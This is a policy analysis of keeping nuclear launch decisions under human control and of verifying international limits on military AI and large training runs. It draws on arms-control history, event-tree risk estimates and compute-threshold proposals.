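China joined the promise in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Chinese account, which Lin quotes, specified human control "instead of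 AI". In September 2026, the Chinese account of the Washington summit extended the idea of human control to AI in general, as Lonergan notes.

The Lima wording is narrower than the Western wording. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work of informing that decision, where AI is most likely to be used. Scharre and Depp still call the Chinese commitment a valuable first step, and in June 2026 they described overall progress as modest.

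Neither statement includes Russia or covers uncrewed platforms, so most of Kahn's proposal remains undone. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) observes that governments have found it easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

They have also resisted a broader demand from other countries. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* called for human control over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear powers to publish policies on how they would ensure this. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson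 and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

The vote suggests that the nuclear powers don't want others to define their promise of human control or ask how they are carrying it out. It doesn't prove this, because a government could promise human control of a launch and, without contradicting itself, oppose a text that covers much more. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime".

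Domestic law could make the promise more durable. In April 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress had imposed a similar requirement on strategic missile defences in the 1980s. Depp and Scharre see an advantage in such a law because a later administration could not drop it without Congress.

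### How a human can be in the loop and still not in control

In Lin's most telling example, software handles every step from processing satellite and radar data to giving the president a confident recommendation. The president makes the decision, so a human is technically in the loop, but the president's only information comes from the machine. The 2022 wording might exclude this arrangement, depending on which actions count as critical to informing a decision, but the 2024 wording would not.

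People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which researchers call automation bias. Johnson suggests they may do so because they assume that a computer's answer rests on hard science, that it has processed more than a human could follow, or that the machine will outsmart them if they object. In 2003, early in the Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre stress that humans were in the loop both times, but did not fully understand the automated systems they were supposed to control.

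The faulty information may even come from outside the nuclear system. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal command arrangements. But he considers the use of AI in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems all but certain. Leaders might then rely on AI without knowing it.

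AI could also cause a nuclear crisis from outside the chain of command. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked.

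Three weeks after the Lima statement, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that promises of human control create a false sense of security. They object that there is no simple way to verify such a promise. Even if a government keeps its promise, its operators may trust a faulty system, or distrust a sound one and hesitate when speed matters.

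Some of these problems have practical remedies. The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. They also suggest that software trained to spot a missile being fuelled should report "fueling" rather than "preparing to launch", so that analysts draw their own conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends keeping early-warning systems separate from those that authorise a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. A government could adopt any of these measures without waiting for its rivals, and they would give the human a better basis for judgment.

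### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan instead want countries to commit to a limit on the chance of an accident, with each country deciding how to stay below it. They take the idea from nuclear reactor regulation.

American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features, such as backup systems, without working out how likely each accident was. A 1975 study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the chance of each. Regulators expanded their research into it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet,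 but who may use either a ripcord or an automatic device to open it.

Saltini and Pan suggest starting from the goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. Governments could then agree on a measurable limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each would test its own system against the limit, whether or not the system used AI.

One tool for this is an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard. Saltini and Pan describe one that begins when an AI hallucinates (makes up) data about a threat. They give no probabilities, so the following example uses invented numbers.

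| Step | Alert operators | Operators who defer to the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False threat data arises | 0.1 times a year | 0.1 times a year |
| Backup systems miss it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Operators miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders act on it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 100,000,000 a year | 5 in 10,000,000 a year |

With alert operators, the risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, a tenth of the ceiling. If the operators defer to the machine half the time, the risk rises fiftyfold, to five times the ceiling, even though humans are still in the loop at two points. To stay within the ceiling, the operators would have to catch at least nine in ten of the false warnings that reached them.

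The method also accounts for ways AI can lower the risk. If a better AI made false threat data ten times rarer but the operators still deferred to it half the time, the risk would be 5 in 100,000,000, half the ceiling. A promise of human control does not distinguish between the three systems.

This is only one chain of events, and Saltini and Pan's limit applies to all possible starting faults combined. Ten chains as safe as the one with alert operators would together reach that limit.

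### Could anyone measure the risk?

Nobody can confirm a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 by watching for accidents. No country is known to have launched a nuclear weapon by accident since 1945, but there would have been a 44% chance of that record even if the risk had been 1 in 100 every year. An event tree avoids this problem by estimating the probability of each step separately. Engineers can count false alarms, and exercises can show how often operators catch them. But there is very little evidence on how often a leader would act on a false warning that had passed every check.

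Shanahan says no existing model or simulation can capture the whole American command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises essential but insufficient. The Arms Control Association says there is so little real data on nuclear operations that developers would have to train the AI on simulated attacks, and it might learn patterns that mean nothing in practice.

The failures may also have a common cause. If the backup system learned from the same data as the main one, it might make the same mistakes. If it missed one false warning in ten instead of one in 1,000, the risk would be 1 in 1,000,000 even with alert operators, which is ten times the ceiling. A crisis could affect several steps at once, since tired operators and frightened leaders are both more likely to believe a warning. If both groups accepted false warnings half the time, the risk would be 1 in 40,000. An event tree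 can allow for such links, but only if someone knows how strong they are.

A reactor operator also doesn't usually face an enemy trying to corrupt the reactor's instruments. Saltini and Pan list cyberattack among the dangers of AI. An attacker who found a weakness could deliberately cause a failure that is otherwise rare, so past failure rates would be a poor guide to the risk.

Each rival would also have to trust the other's secret estimate. To check the American one, China would need to know how American warning systems fail and how American officers respond, the same knowledge it would need to deceive them. Lin considers any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable, even with intrusive inspections. Saltini and Pan argue that broad safety goals are more practical than detailed rules that would be very hard to verify, but their ceiling is no easier to check than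 the promise they criticise. The ceiling looks more useful as a limit that each government imposes on itself.

Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They call the discussion of how AI might contribute to escalation largely speculative. They accept that probabilistic methods deal poorly with human behaviour and organisational culture, although human behaviour decides whether the system passes in the example above. They also note that reactor regulators kept some prescriptive rules and several layers of safeguards, and they want nuclear command systems to have such layers too. They recommend that Washington and Beijing build on the promise of human control rather than abandon it.

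They concede that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They think the effort would still be worthwhile because it would reveal that promises of human control are inadequate. That doesn't quite follow, since failing to calculate the risk would also count against the ceiling. A government can know whether a person has to approve a launch even if it can't estimate its risk.

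## Can limits on AI be verified without giving away secrets?

Governments could check how a weapon uses AI, or how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Weapons are harder to check, because software determines whether a drone waits for a human command or attacks without one. The largest training runs are easier to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In both cases, an inspection thorough enough to give inspectors confidence may also reveal secrets the owner has good reason to keep.

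### Checking a drone

Lamberth and Scharre suggest two ways to deal with an owner who changes a weapon's software after an inspection. A device on the weapon could alert inspectors whenever the software changes, or the manufacturer could build the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. They warn that an army that improved its software just before a war could set off the alert, and rivals might conclude that the army was cheating.

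Inspectors could instead look for bomb bays, mounting points and guns. That would suit a ban on all armed drones, but in *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argues that it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already have armed drones.

The remaining option is to examine attacks after they happen. In Altmann's scheme, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired. Software then computes a hash of each record. This short code would change if anyone altered a single bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. An international body at first collects only the codes. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, it asks for some of the records and checks that they produce the same codes.

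The hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the software computed the code, but not that the record was true to begin with or that every attack was recorded. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes an approach that relies less on the owner's help. Investigators would examine wrecked drones, which are plentiful in a war like the one in Ukraine, and study how drones behaved in combat. A drone probably acted on its own if it could not receive commands or reacted faster than any human could. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Autonomy may also be just a setting on a drone that an operator can fly, in which case finding from the wreck that the drone could act on its own doesn't establish that it did.

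Both methods work only after an attack, so they can support punishment but can't give warning.

### Daley's test case

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, focuses on training in his August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks because a large training run can produce evidence before the finished model exists. The essay centers on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which developers must declare a training run, accept monitoring or not train at all.

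In Daley's test case, the United States and China agree that anyone carrying out a run above the threshold on covered chips must declare it in advance and let monitors follow it. National laws require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat compares the records with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when something looks wrong. The governments settle beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

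The agreement is meant to give each country warning of the other's next large model, without capping what either could build. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. But if a lead could be decisive, the country ahead would have no reason to give its rival the warning it wanted. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both sides value warning. He also leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real agreement would need.

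### What inspectors learn by accident

Daley's first warning is that the access needed to check compliance also exposes secrets. He takes it from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They ask why states pay for arms races that they could negotiate away. Fear of cheating only partly explains this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. But those inspectors would also learn how to defeat that state in a war.

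Their model expresses the need for monitoring as an inequality. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a state will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, G is the gain from becoming newly armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, τ must be at least one-third. If G rises to 80, τ must be at least two-thirds. So monitoring has to be better when a lead in AI seems more decisive.

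Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a conflict. Past some point, that side would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring is enough to verify compliance while keeping the inspected side safe.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed to enter presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work. Saddam Hussein also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, while senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

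The severity of the problem depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe classify weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. In 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos, which looked nothing like space centres, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

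Military and civilian uses of biotechnology are hard to tell apart, and the technology is used throughout medicine and industry, so an inspection can expose valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Daley notes that ordinary disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls also helped defeat the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" as biotechnology and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, though governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast about AI is an extrapolation, because their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity.

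Daley places training clusters somewhere between silos and biotechnology, because outsiders can find these large industrial sites but can't easily tell what they are doing. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Those facts could also show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

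### Better analysis also means better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier. Daley applies this argument to AI. Software that can find a forbidden run in a mass of data can also be used to draw conclusions from harmless records. Reports of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. The other side can also store the records and analyse them again with better tools, so a government has to consider what they might reveal years later.

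Better monitoring tools are most likely to cause trouble when they work on data that the inspected country must hand over. By contrast, Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites with making the first strategic arms agreement possible, because the superpowers could count missiles without entering each other's bases.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley's last warning is that science can't settle how much verification is enough. In the nuclear test ban talks, the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Kennedy wrote to Nikita Khrushchev that Washington had reduced its request from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, while Moscow said it might accept two or three.

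Neither number was based on seismic measurements. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer. The two governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

Fear of spying was part of the same dispute. In 1962 the departing American ambassador in Moscow reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that inspectors would look for his missiles. But the ambassador thought Khrushchev's wish to hide Soviet weakness probably mattered more, according to the U.S. State Department's *200. Editorial Note*.

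Daley relies here on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose *The Politics of Verification* studies the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered a stable agreement. An earlier article with the same main title, *The politics of verification* (1993), goes further and argues that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw.

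A compute threshold would invite similar arguments. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections would expose real defects, and others would come from people who opposed any agreement. But Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

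### How the problems feed one another

Daley's own contribution is the claim that these problems form a loop. An invented example shows how it might work:

1. China reports each cluster's total computation once a month. It withholds details of individual jobs because they would show how its laboratories work.
2. American analysts can't tell whether several runs below the threshold were parts of one larger run.
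3. Senators who dislike the agreement point to the gap, and the administration asks for daily records and more visits.
4. AI could extract far more from daily records than from monthly totals. Beijing plans for the worst case and offers less, which leaves American analysts with more doubt than before.

The same could happen with the countries reversed. Each government is acting reasonably, and better analysis makes the last step worse.

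Cold War negotiators once got around a similar problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. In later talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it asked for access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The sensor helped, but the governments also had to accept less certainty. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

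### Daley's remedies

The sensor is a good precedent for what Daley calls filterability, which means monitoring that can separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, in a way the inspected party can check. The secretariat would state in advance what each tool could reveal to a capable adversary, test what leaked after repeated queries, limit how long it kept data, and give the inspected country evidence of how it had handled that data.

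Inspection data is harder to filter for AI training than for missiles. The missile sensor had to recognise only one kind of object at one factory, while a training monitor has to add up work across thousands of chips, perhaps in several places, and rule out undeclared chips. Both sides must also trust the filter, since one fears that it leaks and the other that it can be fooled. Daley cites early work on minimal disclosure that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that filtering would work for a whole system against a hostile state. A filter also cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

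His other main proposal is joint testing before governments commit to positions. Laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what a verification system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A warning comes too late if someone has already finished a forbidden training run and copied the model. The group would also test claims about loopholes, using agreed assumptions and independent replication, so that an opponent could not block an agreement just by imagining a way to cheat.

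Daley's model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He admits that two decades is too long for AI. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue, and Altmann points out that two studies by the National Academies did not lead to ratification. Joint testing can give honest negotiators a common set of facts, but it may do little to persuade people who object to the limit itself.

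### A threshold that loses its meaning

Even perfect monitoring of computation would not measure what a model can do. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that developers need about six times less computation each year to get the same performance. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and reach performance that once required 36 times as much computation.

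The table covers a model that initially takes 10^26 operations to train. The assumptions are a 90-day run and chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and do not improve.

| Time | Computation for the same performance | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10^26 operations | about 32,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 5,400 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 |

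If the threshold stays at 10^26, the model falls below it within the first year. If the governments lower it by a factor of six each year, they have to find much smaller clusters and collect records from many more companies, which restarts the loop. The result depends heavily on how fast the computation needed falls. Lamberth and Scharre cite an older figure for image recognition, where it halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of only about six over two years.

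Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold at that level would already have missed them. The company added that public estimates of its training computation have typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders would struggle to check a declaration without access to records.

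Models can also gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, with no new training run. Daley accepts all this and calls the threshold a workable near-term warning sign that governments would have to keep revising. But each revision would reopen the argument over what counts as adequate.

### Is warning worth the price?

Dodge and Hochberg think no such system could work against a hostile government. Their paper argues that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change. (They say Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and they edited it.) This is a good argument against rules on how people use a model, but Daley's test case concerns training.

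They also say that computing time can't be inspected or limited. That is in tension with their own policy of denying China chips, chip-making tools and access to cloud computing, which Washington can't enforce without tracking where chips go and who rents them. They acknowledge that enforcement has gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Gaps like these would also weaken Daley's chip inventories.

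The deeper disagreement is over how long an American lead can last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they want to use that time to stay ahead. If they are right that the lead can last and will matter greatly, Washington would gain little from warning Beijing, and Daley's own condition fails. If the lead is short or uncertain, mutual warning looks more attractive.

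Their prediction that China would cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules is a serious objection to a cap, but a weaker one to an exchange of information. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections during the Cold War because American society was already fairly open and Soviet society was not. The same reasoning may apply to China, provided that Beijing lets the monitors in.

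Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, is more sympathetic to the attempt but doubts that technology is the main obstacle. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) separates two jobs that AI specialists often treat as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's promises. Daley's proposal borrows from both. It would account for chips much as the agency accounts for nuclear material, but to verify an agreement between two rivals. The agency's record is therefore only partial evidence that his system would work.

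Panda and McKeon say that politics at home and abroad has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI. They still want technical work to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. Daley's joint tests could begin similarly, through unofficial exercises that would not require either government to open a data centre.
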